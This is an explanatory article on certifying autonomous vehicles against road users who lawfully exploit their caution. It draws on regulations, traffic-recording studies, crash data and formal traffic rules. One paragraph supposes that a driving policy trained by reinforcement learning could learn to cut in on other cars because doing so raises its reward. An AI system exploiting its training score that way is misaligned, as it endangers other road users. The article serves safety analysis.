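# Safety certification of autonomous vehicles against adversarial but lawful road users

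## Automated vehicles, safety cases and lawful adversaries

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck that can drive itself for at least part of a journey. The standards body SAE International classifies these vehicles from Level 0, where a person drives with at most warnings and momentary help, to Level 5, where the vehicle can drive anywhere a person could. The Congressional Research Service reported in *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) that private cars were on sale with Level 2 and Level 3 systems, which still need a person to supervise or take over. Level 4 vehicles can operate without a driver within set areas and conditions, and already serve as taxis in several American cities, including Phoenix and Los Angeles. Nobody sells a Level 5 vehicle.

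Most safety engineering for automated vehicles deals with faults and mistakes, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian or a driver who runs a red light. A lawful adversary instead obeys every traffic rule but chooses movements that make the automated vehicle crash, stop or give way. Certifying a vehicle against such a person requires showing that it stays acceptably safe whatever they lawfully do. This is harder if the person gives no warning. Drivers usually signal what they are about to do with an indicator, a gesture or a look, and a vehicle that relies on these signals is vulnerable to anyone who omits them.

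### The driving system and its operating conditions

Certification examines the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver while it is switched on. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) says this task includes steering, speeding up and slowing down, monitoring the surroundings, responding to events, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable through lights, horn, signals and gestures. Because signalling is part of the driving task, regulators can require it of the ADS, but they have no comparable control over what other road users do.

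The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. The Commission's definition also includes time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic. If the system performs badly in snow or at motorway speeds, the maker can exclude those conditions from the ODD. Hostile drivers are harder to exclude, because no map shows where they are and the car usually cannot detect one until the manoeuvre has begun.

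### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, the case should be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) starts with a top-level claim, for example that the vehicle is safe enough to operate in its ODD, and splits it into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test result or software analysis, supports each one directly. A written rationale connects the evidence to the claims.

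Safety case arguments are usually inductive, so their premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises, taken as true, would give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. A sound argument can therefore become unsound even if the vehicle doesn't change. For example, the premise that drivers rarely move into the lane a few metres ahead of the car may be true in the first year of service and false in the third, once local drivers have learned that the car always brakes for them. For this reason, Wagner and Carlan want developers to keep the case up to date throughout the vehicle's life, with measurements that warn when a claim may have become false.

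Simon Burton, then at the car-parts maker Bosch, set out what a safety case must show in a post for the University of York, *Making the case for safety* (2020). The developers have to understand the ODD well enough to specify safe behaviour in it, identify the hazards, set a target for each one, and reduce the chance that unknown dangerous situations remain. Burton also names deliberate manipulation as a source of hazards that cuts across all the others, giving as examples cyber-attacks and stickers that make a camera read a stop sign as a speed limit. Both examples involve tampering with the vehicle's electronics or the road's equipment. A defence that relies on detecting intrusion or damage would miss a lawful adversary, who does not tamper with anything.

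### Approval before sale and certification by the maker

Countries differ in who reads the safety case and when. The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle type before it goes on the market. Under the older EU directive, as summarised on EUR-Lex, the Union's legal database, a national technical service tests the vehicle type, the national approval authority issues a certificate, and the other member states recognise it.

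In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no official approves the vehicles first. James Owens explained this system of self-certification in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology* while he led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The standards cover a fairly small part of the vehicle, but every vehicle also has to avoid presenting an unreasonable risk to safety. NHTSA enforces that general duty by investigation and recall once vehicles are on the market. This timing matters for lawful adversaries because a hostile driver may find a weakness before any outside assessor has looked for it.

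Self-certification and type approval can both use safety cases. A truck bill that leaders of a US House committee released in May 2026 would keep self-certification but have makers certify through a safety case, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved what UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, including UN Regulation No. 185 for countries with type approval. The co-chair of the drafting group had told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) record. That shift could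 help with adversaries, because a maker can tune a vehicle to a fixed list of tests, but a hostile driver may do things those tests don't cover.

### Four kinds of road user

The people and machines that an automated vehicle meets can be classified by whether they follow the traffic rules and whether they choose their movements to affect the vehicle.

| Road user | Keeps to the rules | Chooses movements for their effect on the vehicle | How a lane change might go |
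|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Yes | No | Indicates, waits for a large gap |
| Careless | Not always, and not on purpose | No | Moves across without a proper look |
| Rule-breaking | No, knowingly | Sometimes | Crosses a solid line at excessive speed |
| Lawful adversary | Yes | Yes | Takes the smallest gap the rules allow |

Drivers move between these rows, sometimes within one journey, but the distinction matters because the safety case needs a different premise for each. Traffic surveys can show how often drivers are careless. The law and the police limit rule-breaking to some extent, and when it causes a crash the manufacturer can at least point to the offence. Neither premise works for lawful adversaries, because the police have no reason to stop them and their movements do not follow the frequencies in a survey.

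European law does not clearly cover lawful adversaries. Under the Commission's definition of operational safety, an ADS must not pose unreasonable risk when hazards arise from "reasonably foreseeable misuse/errors" by its occupants or by other road users. That wording clearly includes carelessness, but a driver who cuts in lawfully and on purpose has made no error, and it is debatable whether the manoeuvre is "misuse".

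Lawful adversaries come from three sources. The most familiar is a person who acts deliberately, perhaps to get ahead in a queue, amuse passengers or stage a crash.

Another automated vehicle can also act as a lawful adversary without anyone intending it. Developers can train the software that chooses a vehicle's manoeuvres by reinforcement learning, in which a program drives many simulated trips and a training procedure adjusts it towards whatever earned a higher score. Suppose the score rewards short journeys and penalises collisions and broken rules. If the surrounding cars always brake when someone moves in front of them, moving in saves a few seconds without a penalty, so the training strengthens the habit. The result is a policy (a rule that turns what the vehicle senses into what it does) that pushes in. This is an inference from how the training works.

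The remaining source is adversarial search, a test algorithm that tries out movements of other road users, normally in simulation, to find those that make the tested vehicle fail. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, call this approach falsification and distinguish it from sampling that tries to cover as many situations as possible with the least effort. The search harms nobody and is meant to find dangerous movements before a hostile person or a trained policy might find them on the road.

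### A car moves in 10 metres ahead

For example, an automated car is driving along a straight road at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when another car, travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), moves into its lane 10 m ahead, measured from bumper to bumper. The automated car is then closing on it at 5 m/s.

The Commission defines time to collision as the time left before a crash if neither vehicle changes speed. On a straight road that is the gap divided by the closing speed, here 10 m / 5 m/s = 2 seconds. This makes the situation seem safer than it is. At 25 m/s the automated car covers 10 m in 0.4 seconds, so it is following far more closely than driving instructors advise.

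If the other driver holds 20 m/s, the automated car has to slow by 5 m/s before the gap closes. If the other driver brakes, the automated car has to lose more speed in less time, and the 2-second figure no longer applies. The outcome depends on how soon the sensors register the sideways movement, how long the brakes take to act and how hard each car can slow down. Signalling well before the manoeuvre would give the automated car more time to respond, since its first evidence would otherwise be the sideways movement.

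### The worst permitted movement and the average record

An adversarially optimised movement is the worst one for the tested vehicle among all the movements that some stated limits permit. In the encounter above, the other driver can vary the gap, the entry speed, and when and how hard to brake, and each combination is one movement. A person finds a bad one by practice, a policy by training against a score, and a search algorithm by computation. "Worst" also needs a measure, which could be the smallest remaining gap, the speed at impact or, for someone who only wants to block the car, how long it stands still.

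A maker's most natural evidence of safety is a record of miles and crashes, and such a record averages over the movements that ordinary traffic happens to produce. Let *A* be the set of permitted movements, *P(a)* the share of encounters in which ordinary traffic produces the movement *a*, and *c(a)* the probability that the tested vehicle then crashes. The record estimates

average crash rate = Σ *P(a)* · *c(a)*, summed over all *a* in *A*.

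Against an adversary who knows the vehicle's weaknesses, the relevant figure is

worst-case crash rate = the largest *c(a)* for any *a* in *A*.

The shares *P(a)* no longer appear. Suppose that one particular cut-in always makes the vehicle crash, that it happens by chance once in a million cut-ins, and that the vehicle handles all the others. The vehicle then crashes once per million cut-ins on average, but a driver who has learned the movement causes a crash every time. If such drivers account for only one cut-in in 10,000, the overall rate rises about a hundredfold, to about 101 crashes per million, even though the vehicle has not changed.

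The manufacturer's driving record already includes any hostile drivers its vehicles met while collecting their miles, so it is good evidence about the traffic of that period. It is weak evidence about a later period in which more people have learned how to exploit the vehicles. People have more to gain from learning to exploit software than from learning to unsettle a human driver, because every car in a fleet running the same version probably shares the weakness, whereas what works on one human driver is little guide to what will work on the next.

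Zhao and colleagues also object that a large mileage total "can be deceptive". If most of the miles come from quiet, familiar motorways, each further mile adds very little evidence. They propose measuring coverage instead, by dividing the situations in the ODD into small regions, testing a sample from each, and reporting the share of regions with a safe result. This is a better measure, but it can still miss situations that an adversary could exploit. If 99,990 of 100,000 regions have safe results, coverage is 99.99%, but a hostile driver would try to create situations from the other ten. A region can also contain a failure that its one sample missed.

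The European definitions also lean towards averages. The Commission defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A vehicle could easily meet that test and still fail every time another road user makes a particular manoeuvre. The Commission's list of critical scenarios includes unexpected conditions with "an exceptionally low probability of occurrence", but a driver can create such a condition at will.

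The unrestricted worst case is still not a sensible target. No vehicle can avoid a car that cuts in one metre ahead and brakes as hard as its tyres allow. Zhao and colleagues note that some situations leave too little distance for any safe outcome, and that assessors need to do extra work to confirm which ones. A worst-case claim is therefore meaningful only once somebody has defined an adversary set, which is the range of movements by other road users that the maker undertakes to handle.

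That dependence determines the order of the work. The people who build or judge the case first find out who tries to exploit driverless cars and which movements they use, and they use this to set limits on what the adversary may do. Within those limits, they choose which collisions the vehicle must avoid, often with the help of a reference driver, a computable model of a competent and careful human. They prove what they can for every permitted movement, with or without assuming that other road users signal, and search for failures where they have no proof. They then interpret the crashes found in the search, because some would have happened to any driver and others expose a defect. They can write the safety argument only after this, and an authority or the maker itself will have to take responsibility for it.

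## Finding out who exploits driverless cars and what they do

Evidence about people who exploit driverless cars is scarce because crash reports rarely include a driver's reasons for a manoeuvre, and there is usually no report when the car brakes in time. Most of what researchers know comes from traffic recordings, small experiments, passengers' accounts and the press.

### Why a car that always yields invites exploitation

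Adam Millard-Ball's economic argument in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) compares a pedestrian's encounter with an approaching car to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way, even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car is never drunk or distracted, and it obeys the law, so a pedestrian who knows this can step out and expect it to stop.

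A simple inequality captures the reasoning. Let *T* be the time a person saves by going first, *C* the cost of being hit, measured in the same units, and *p* the probability that the car fails to stop. Going first pays when

*p* · *C* < *T*.

Suppose stepping out in front of a car saves a pedestrian 5 seconds, and the pedestrian considers being hit as bad as losing 10 million seconds, or about four months. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in two million. A driver who is sometimes distracted may not meet that standard. People gain more by stepping out in front of an automated car as it becomes better at stopping.

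Millard-Ball's argument that pedestrians can cross safely holds only if the car has room to brake. A car travelling at 25 m/s that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 65 m to stop, so stepping out 40 m ahead of it is still dangerous. He also assumed that people can tell which cars are driverless, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* pointed out.

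Riley Rojas, a driver in Austin, Texas, says in a video described in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* that she goes ahead of Waymo's driverless taxis at stop signs even when they have priority, because she knows they will stop. Rojas is only one driver, and taking another car's priority breaks the rules, but a driver with the same expectation could lawfully take a small gap in front of a driverless car.

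### Cutting in

Waymo publishes recordings of its cars and the traffic around them. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 of these, each 9.1 seconds long, from American cities including San Francisco and Phoenix. Their program found 706 occasions when a human driver moved in ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of another vehicle nearby. The median gap was 7.58 m ahead of the Waymo and 9.57 m ahead of the others. The difference was similar among vehicles travelling at similar speeds (7.51 m against 9.25 m).

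The effect is modest. If someone picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the gap ahead of the Waymo would be smaller about 57% of the time. Drivers took gaps under 10 m more often ahead of the Waymo (68.0% against 51.8%) but gaps under 5 m less often (9.1% against 14.4%). This looks more like drivers taking an easy opening than trying to cause a crash.

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers deliberately exploit the car's caution, while others have come to feel safe in a smaller gap because the car brakes so reliably. They acknowledge that they could not observe intent. They also treat the larger speed difference in cut-ins ahead of the Waymo as a sign of exploitation, because they say drivers were closing on it faster. Their own figures contradict this, since in 91.4% of those cut-ins the other driver was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the Waymo was not gaining on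 them.

The distances may also be unreliable. The smallest distance during a lane change should never exceed the gap at entry, but the median smallest distance ahead of the Waymo is 12.10 m, which is more than the median gap at entry. If the same error affects both groups, the comparison between them could still hold.

In the example, the car that moves in 10 m ahead at 20 m/s therefore leaves an ordinary gap, but the closing speed is unusual. The Waymo was closing on the other car in only 61 of the 706 cut-ins, and the median time to collision in those was about 10 seconds, compared with 2 seconds in the example. A maker that based its adversary set on typical cut-ins would include gaps this short but could easily leave out the closing speed that makes the manoeuvre dangerous.

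One cut-in that the researchers replayed was much more like the example. The other driver entered 7.6 m ahead of the Waymo, which was closing at 3.0 m/s, and then braked. By the end of the lane change, the gap was 5.0 m and the time to collision was 1.1 seconds. The Waymo slowed, and the gap widened slightly. The other driver may have braked to interfere with the Waymo or because traffic ahead was slowing.

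Passengers have noticed similar behaviour. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one participant said that other cars "dare to cut in front of it", and another described constant hard braking in Wuhan, China, as drivers changed lanes or overtook. These are impressions of a cautious car and are not supported by counts.

Some drivers are probably more inclined than others to exploit driverless cars. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* describes a study that compared aggressive, moderate and defensive drivers as they dealt with human drivers and with automated cars programmed to be more defensive than the average human. Only the aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of the automated cars. If the same is true on the road, the average cut-in understates what the most aggressive drivers do.

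### Stepping out and blocking the road

*Wait or cross?* (2026) includes, in a table of earlier research, a 2022 Australian survey in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross the road in risky situations when the vehicle was automated. People may not act on that intention in front of a real car.

In the crossing experiment in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, participants behaved worse towards automated cars than towards human drivers when the automated cars posed less risk. Some said they crossed "without hesitation" because they relied on the cars to be passive. One did not wait for the blue light that signalled the car was slowing down.

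In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) at the University of Lincoln asked 27 people to cross the path of a real automated vehicle 20 times each. For safety, they limited the vehicle to 0.2 m/s and made participants walk about 3.5 times more slowly than usual. The vehicle did not always yield. It chose its speed using a model called Sequential Chicken, which divides the approach into squares and has the pedestrian and the vehicle each move one square (slow) or two (fast) per turn. In the model, slowing down loses time, and a collision counts as a larger loss of time for both sides.

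The value of each position depends on the positions that could follow it, so a program can work backwards from the collision point to find the best strategy for each side. Under these strategies, both sides become more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to. The chance that the vehicle will keep going gives the pedestrian a reason to stop.

The pedestrian went first in 57% of the 572 recorded conflicts with the vehicle. The model fitted the participants' behaviour best when it treated a collision as equivalent to losing only 3 seconds. By the inequality above, someone who valued a collision that way would accept a one-in-three chance of it to save one second, so the participants clearly did not expect a real impact. Soni and Fox suggest that participants may have trusted the safety operator on board to stop the vehicle, or that the 3 seconds partly reflect the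 discomfort of a near miss.

The operator had to make three emergency stops. The participants who caused them said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that protection. Three incidents are too few to estimate a rate, but the researchers did learn the participants' intent. The behavior matches Millard-Ball's prediction about what people do when they know the vehicle will stop.

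Blocking a driverless taxi requires even less skill. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), which summarises reporting by the New York Times, describes a man in San Francisco who trapped three passengers in a Waymo for six minutes in January while he punched its windows. The car drove off once he had moved far enough away. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo and tried to open its doors. These were attacks, so the people involved don't count as lawful adversaries. But the first car was stuck because a person stood close to it, and someone could have much the same effect by lingering on a crossing. The article gives no figures for how often this happens.

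### Cars that do not always yield

Waymo has already made its cars less deferential. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said cars that are too passive become disruptive, and that the company needed the change to expand in San Francisco. The recordings that Alhuraish and colleagues used come from a dataset that Waymo's researchers presented in 2021, so they show how people treated an earlier, more cautious car.

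Another approach is to deter exploitation by punishing it. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes an online experiment in which people took the right of way from automated cars in a simplified driving task. The title refers to game theory, where a Stackelberg leader commits to a strategy first and the other players respond to it. A car that adapted its driving to punish this behaviour significantly reduced repeat offences. The paper left open how such a policy would work alongside a real car's built-in safety features.

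A punishing manoeuvre could put someone at risk, and the Sequential Chicken strategy works only if the car sometimes refuses to yield. A manufacturer that adopts either method would have to justify it in the safety case. Soni and Fox think the car could threaten something milder than a collision, such as coming uncomfortably close to the pedestrian.

### One automated car against another

Millard-Ball also predicted that automated cars might cut in front of each other, each relying on the other to brake. There appears to be no documented case of one automated car's driving policy exploiting another's caution in this way.

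In December 2025, three Waymo cars blocked each other on a dead-end street in San Francisco. Two appeared to have touched, according to MotorBiscuit's *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood*. All three belonged to the same company and none gained anything, so this was a deadlock rather than exploitation.

Federal crash data would be a poor place to look for exploitation between automated cars. California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle 'Standoff' in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* found more than 1,400 Waymo crashes reported between July 2021 and November 2025, with no indication of whether the other vehicle was automated. Successful exploitation would often cause no crash, because the other car would brake.

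### How much exploitation could be in the crash records

Waymo compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77 for human drivers. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, and the human figures exclude freeways.

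A smaller independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

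Waymo's improvement varies greatly by type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles, sideways | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Some may have followed a cut-in or deliberate braking, and in others an inattentive driver may have run into the back of the Waymo. Even if hostile drivers had provoked all 88 of these crashes, that would be one every 3.1 million miles, which limits how much harm this kind of exploitation can have done so far.

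*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) gives a rough upper limit on the number of crashes in its data caused by deliberate braking. It covers 1,099 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles, taken from Californian and federal reports. Human drivers ran into the back of these vehicles 252 times, and the reverse happened 67 times. A person was driving the Level 4 vehicle in 72% of those 67 crashes, so the automated system hit the vehicle ahead in about 19. Any crash in which someone braked on purpose and caused the automated system to run into them would be among those 19. The reports do not show whether this happened, and they omit every case in which the car stopped in time.

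Abdel-Aty and Ding also matched each of 548 Level 4 crashes with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at similar places and times. The automated crashes had higher odds of occurring at dawn or dusk (odds ratio 5.25) or during a turn (1.99). Because the comparison includes only crashes, these ratios do not measure risk per mile. They could still help an assessor decide where to look for weaknesses, since a hostile driver can choose to act at dusk or while the automated car is turning.

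*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case-control study for the claim that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happen without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and uses it to argue that tests should cover routine driving as well as rare events. The case-control study does not give that figure, but it reports that about 5% of the crashes happened at work zones or the scenes of earlier incidents, and that 1.8% involved inattention or poor driving. Subtracting both leaves about 93%, which may be where the claim comes from. However, only 73% of the crashes happened in clear weather, and nearly half of the sample were human-supervised Level 2 vehicles.

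Even an exact 90% figure would not show that lawful adversaries are rare. If a driver deliberately but lawfully cut in on a dry road in daylight and caused a crash, the records would probably show ordinary conditions and no dangerous behaviour, so the crash would count towards the 90%.

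## Setting limits on the adversary: lawful, foreseeable and physically possible behaviour

Crash records and traffic recordings show little about what a hostile driver might do, so a manufacturer has to decide which movements its safety case will cover. The narrowest reasonable set contains only movements that the traffic rules allow. A wider set adds violations that the manufacturer can foresee, such as a driver running a red light. The widest set contains every physically possible movement, limited only by tyre grip, engine power and human running speed.

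### What a safety case gains and loses with each set

Physically possible behaviour includes all foreseeable behaviour, which in turn includes all lawful behaviour. Allowing the adversary more behaviours cannot lower the worst-case crash rate, so a vehicle that is safe against everything physically possible is also safe against lawful and careless drivers.

A claim that an automated car is safe against every physically possible behaviour needs no assumptions about laws, habits or motives, but no manufacturer could make that claim for a car that drives normally. If a car travelling alongside, 1 m away, swerves towards the automated car with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², it hits it in about 0.6 seconds. To be safe from this, the automated car could never drive next to anyone.

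The set of lawful movements is much smaller than the set of physically possible ones, and the manufacturer can treat anything outside it as another road user's offence. But ordinary drivers often break the rules. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) turned German motorway rules into formulas and checked eight of them against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Only 37% of the vehicles kept all eight rules, even though each recording lasted just several seconds. A safety case limited to lawful movements would therefore leave out most of the surrounding traffic.

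The foreseeable set includes common traffic violations, but somebody has to decide how rare a violation must be before the manufacturer can ignore it. A hostile driver can make a rare movement common by repeating it, so the set should include every lawful movement, however rare. Choosing movements by frequency alone would exclude the unusual lawful ones, which are the most useful to a lawful adversary.

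### Whether the cut-in is lawful

Traffic codes combine precise rules with open-ended duties. A camera can show that a driver broke a speed limit, crossed a solid line or ignored a priority sign, but judging whether a driver took due care requires an opinion about what was reasonable.

The main international code is the Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), whose member countries must align their traffic rules with it. Germany does this through its national traffic code, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013). Open-ended duties govern each step of the example in which a car cuts in 10 m ahead at 20 m/s.

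| What the other driver does | Vienna Convention | German code |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in 10 m ahead | Must first make sure that this will not endanger drivers behind (Article 14) | Must rule out any danger to others (§ 7(5)) |
| Slows appreciably | Must avoid danger and undue inconvenience to others (Article 17) | Must not obstruct others more than the circumstances make unavoidable (§ 1(2)) |
| Brakes hard | Needs a safety reason (Article 17) | Needs a compelling reason (§ 4(1)) |

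Both codes also require drivers to indicate before changing lanes, so a driver who doesn't indicate breaks the law even if the car follows the same path.

Whether the cut-in endangers anyone depends partly on how quickly the vehicle behind reacts. If the other driver holds 20 m/s and the automated car reacts in 0.3 seconds, the car can avoid a collision by braking gently, at about 1.5 m/s². A human who took 1.5 seconds to react would have only 2.5 m of the gap left and would need to brake at 5 m/s². A lane change that is lawful in front of the automated car could therefore be unlawful in front of a human driver.

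Braking afterwards is easier to judge in principle. Both codes prohibit braking hard for no reason but allow it when traffic ahead has stopped. But the automated car may be unable to see past the other vehicle, and both kinds of braking look the same from behind.

### Whether intent matters

UVS Oberösterreich (1993), an Austrian administrative tribunal, ruled that a driver commits the country's lane-change offence as soon as another road user actually has to brake, whether the driver intended this or simply failed to check. The automated car in the example has to brake, so under this ruling the cut-in is unlawful whatever the driver's motive.

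Motive can matter more under the German duty not to obstruct others. A driver who moves in to reach an exit may have no better option, but one who does so only to slow the automated car down could easily have avoided it and so probably breaks the rule.

British law treats intent differently from one offence to the next, as Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ethics of automated vehicles*. Intention is irrelevant to speeding. For careless driving, a court asks whether the driving fell below what it would expect of a competent and careful driver, and takes account of anything the accused is shown to have known. Knowing that a particular automated car reacted badly to cut-ins could therefore count against a driver. A court can find driving inconsiderate only if it inconvenienced other people, and it is unclear who those people would be if a driver blocked an empty driverless taxi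 on an otherwise quiet street.

Open-ended legal duties, such as the duty not to endanger others, make it hard to certify a vehicle against lawful behaviour. If a lane change is lawful only when it endangers nobody, the claim that a vehicle can handle every lawful lane change is almost true by definition. A manufacturer could even argue that its car's slow reactions make more cut-ins unlawful, and so reduce the set the car has to handle.

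The manufacturer can avoid this circularity by defining the lawful set through precise rules alone. A movement would count as lawful unless an observer could show from recorded positions, speeds and signals that it broke one of them. The 10 m cut-in would then count as lawful, even though a German court might convict the driver. This definition is more lenient towards hostile drivers than the law is, but it makes the safety claim testable.

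### Turning traffic rules into formulas

To check traffic rules automatically, researchers write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first write the structure of a rule using abstract terms such as "safe distance", and then define each term by positions, speeds and accelerations.

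The rule that a driver must keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes is a good example. In simplified notation, the version by Maierhofer and colleagues is

**G** ( same lane ∧ other vehicle ahead ∧ ¬**O**[0, 3 s] (cut-in starts) ⟹ gap > *d* ).

**G** means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⟹ means "implies". **O**[0, 3 s] means "at some point in the last 3 seconds". The formula therefore requires the automated car to keep a gap larger than *d* behind any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle started cutting in within the last 3 seconds. The safe distance is

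*d* = *v*²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*) + *v* · *t*,

where *v* and *u* are the speeds of the automated car and the vehicle ahead, *b* and *c* are their strongest braking, and *t* is the automated car's reaction time. The first and last terms add up to the distance the automated car needs to stop, and the middle term is the distance the vehicle ahead covers while stopping.

Maierhofer and colleagues set *b* at 10 m/s², *c* at 10.5 m/s² and *t* at 0.3 seconds. The required distance in the example is then 31.25 − 19.05 + 7.5 = 19.7 m, almost twice the actual gap. The automated car has 3 seconds to restore a safe distance before it breaks the rule. If the other driver holds 20 m/s, the automated car can do this by braking at about 2.4 m/s² once it has reacted. It would then be travelling at 18.5 m/s only 3.7 m behind the other car, which is safe under the formula. With a reaction time of 1 second, the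 required distance at those speeds would be about 16.7 m, so the choice of numbers matters as much as the logic of the rule.

Different formal versions of the same traffic code can also differ on whether the adversary is acting lawfully. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) requires any vehicle changing lanes to leave a safe distance to the vehicle behind, a rule that the other car in the example breaks. Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway rules contain no such duty and leave it to the automated car to drop back.

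Esterle and colleagues tested their version of the formula on recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China and found that about one lane change in four violated it. Either those lane changes were unlawful or the formula is stricter than the law. The recordings came from a dataset that focuses on dense traffic, so the share of violations is probably lower on quiet roads.

Open-ended duties are harder to translate into formulas. For the rule against unnecessary braking, Maierhofer and colleagues replace "abruptly" with a threshold of 2 m/s² and judge whether the driver had a reason to brake from the distance to the vehicle ahead and how hard that vehicle is braking. Only vehicles count as a reason, so a driver who brakes hard for a deer on an empty road violates the formula without breaking the law. A longer list of reasons would help, but nobody can list every good reason to brake. Maierhofer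 and colleagues suggest that traffic codes are imprecise because courts have to be able to decide cases with little evidence.

Some rules are vague or conflict with each other. Esterle and colleagues found no agreed figure for the "dense" traffic in which German drivers may pass on the right. The German traffic code lets drivers overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed, which a court has interpreted as 10 km/h faster for lorries. Where a lane ends, drivers should merge alternately, but another rule gives priority to the main carriageway of a motorway, and the code doesn't specify which rule takes precedence. A merging driver may not force their way in if another driver refuses to make room, and courts often divide the blame after a crash. A hostile driver could exploit this by closing the gap whenever an automated car tries to merge.

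One way to handle conflicts between rules is a rulebook, which ranks them so that a vehicle can break a minor rule to keep a more important one, for example by crossing a line to avoid a collision. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) review this and other methods in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, and note that encoding a whole traffic code takes so much work that researchers often start with a few rules. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) covers the translation of traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language.

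Most of these formulas describe what the automated car must do, but an adversary set needs a different kind of formula, one that describes what others might do to the car. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) explains that traffic rules mostly use "always", because a driver must keep them at every moment. Formulas for dangerous disturbances mostly use "eventually" and "until", because they describe a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking. A manufacturer needs both kinds to search for lawful disturbances.

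### What IEEE 2846 requires manufacturers to assume

The engineering standard IEEE 2846 covers reasonably foreseeable behaviour. It requires developers to make a minimum set of assumptions about other road users when they build safety-related models, such as the formulas a car uses to choose its following distance. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

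The standard describes a few common situations and lists, for each type of road user, the properties of their motion for which the developer must assume limits. When following another vehicle, for example, the developer must assume a maximum braking rate for it. For a vehicle alongside, the list includes sideways speed, sideways acceleration and reaction time. The scenarios also include drivers who ignore priority at intersections and pedestrians who cross against the signal, so lawful behaviour is not one of the assumptions.

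IEEE 2846 does not set values for these limits, and the values chosen can decide whether a cut-in is judged safe. Suppose the driver in the example brakes immediately after cutting in, and the automated car reacts after 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s². The automated car avoids a crash if the other driver brakes at up to about 6.9 m/s². A manufacturer that assumed a maximum of 6 m/s² could therefore call the cut-in safe. A German regulation that IEEE cites uses 10 m/s² for vehicles ahead, and with that figure the model predicts a crash.

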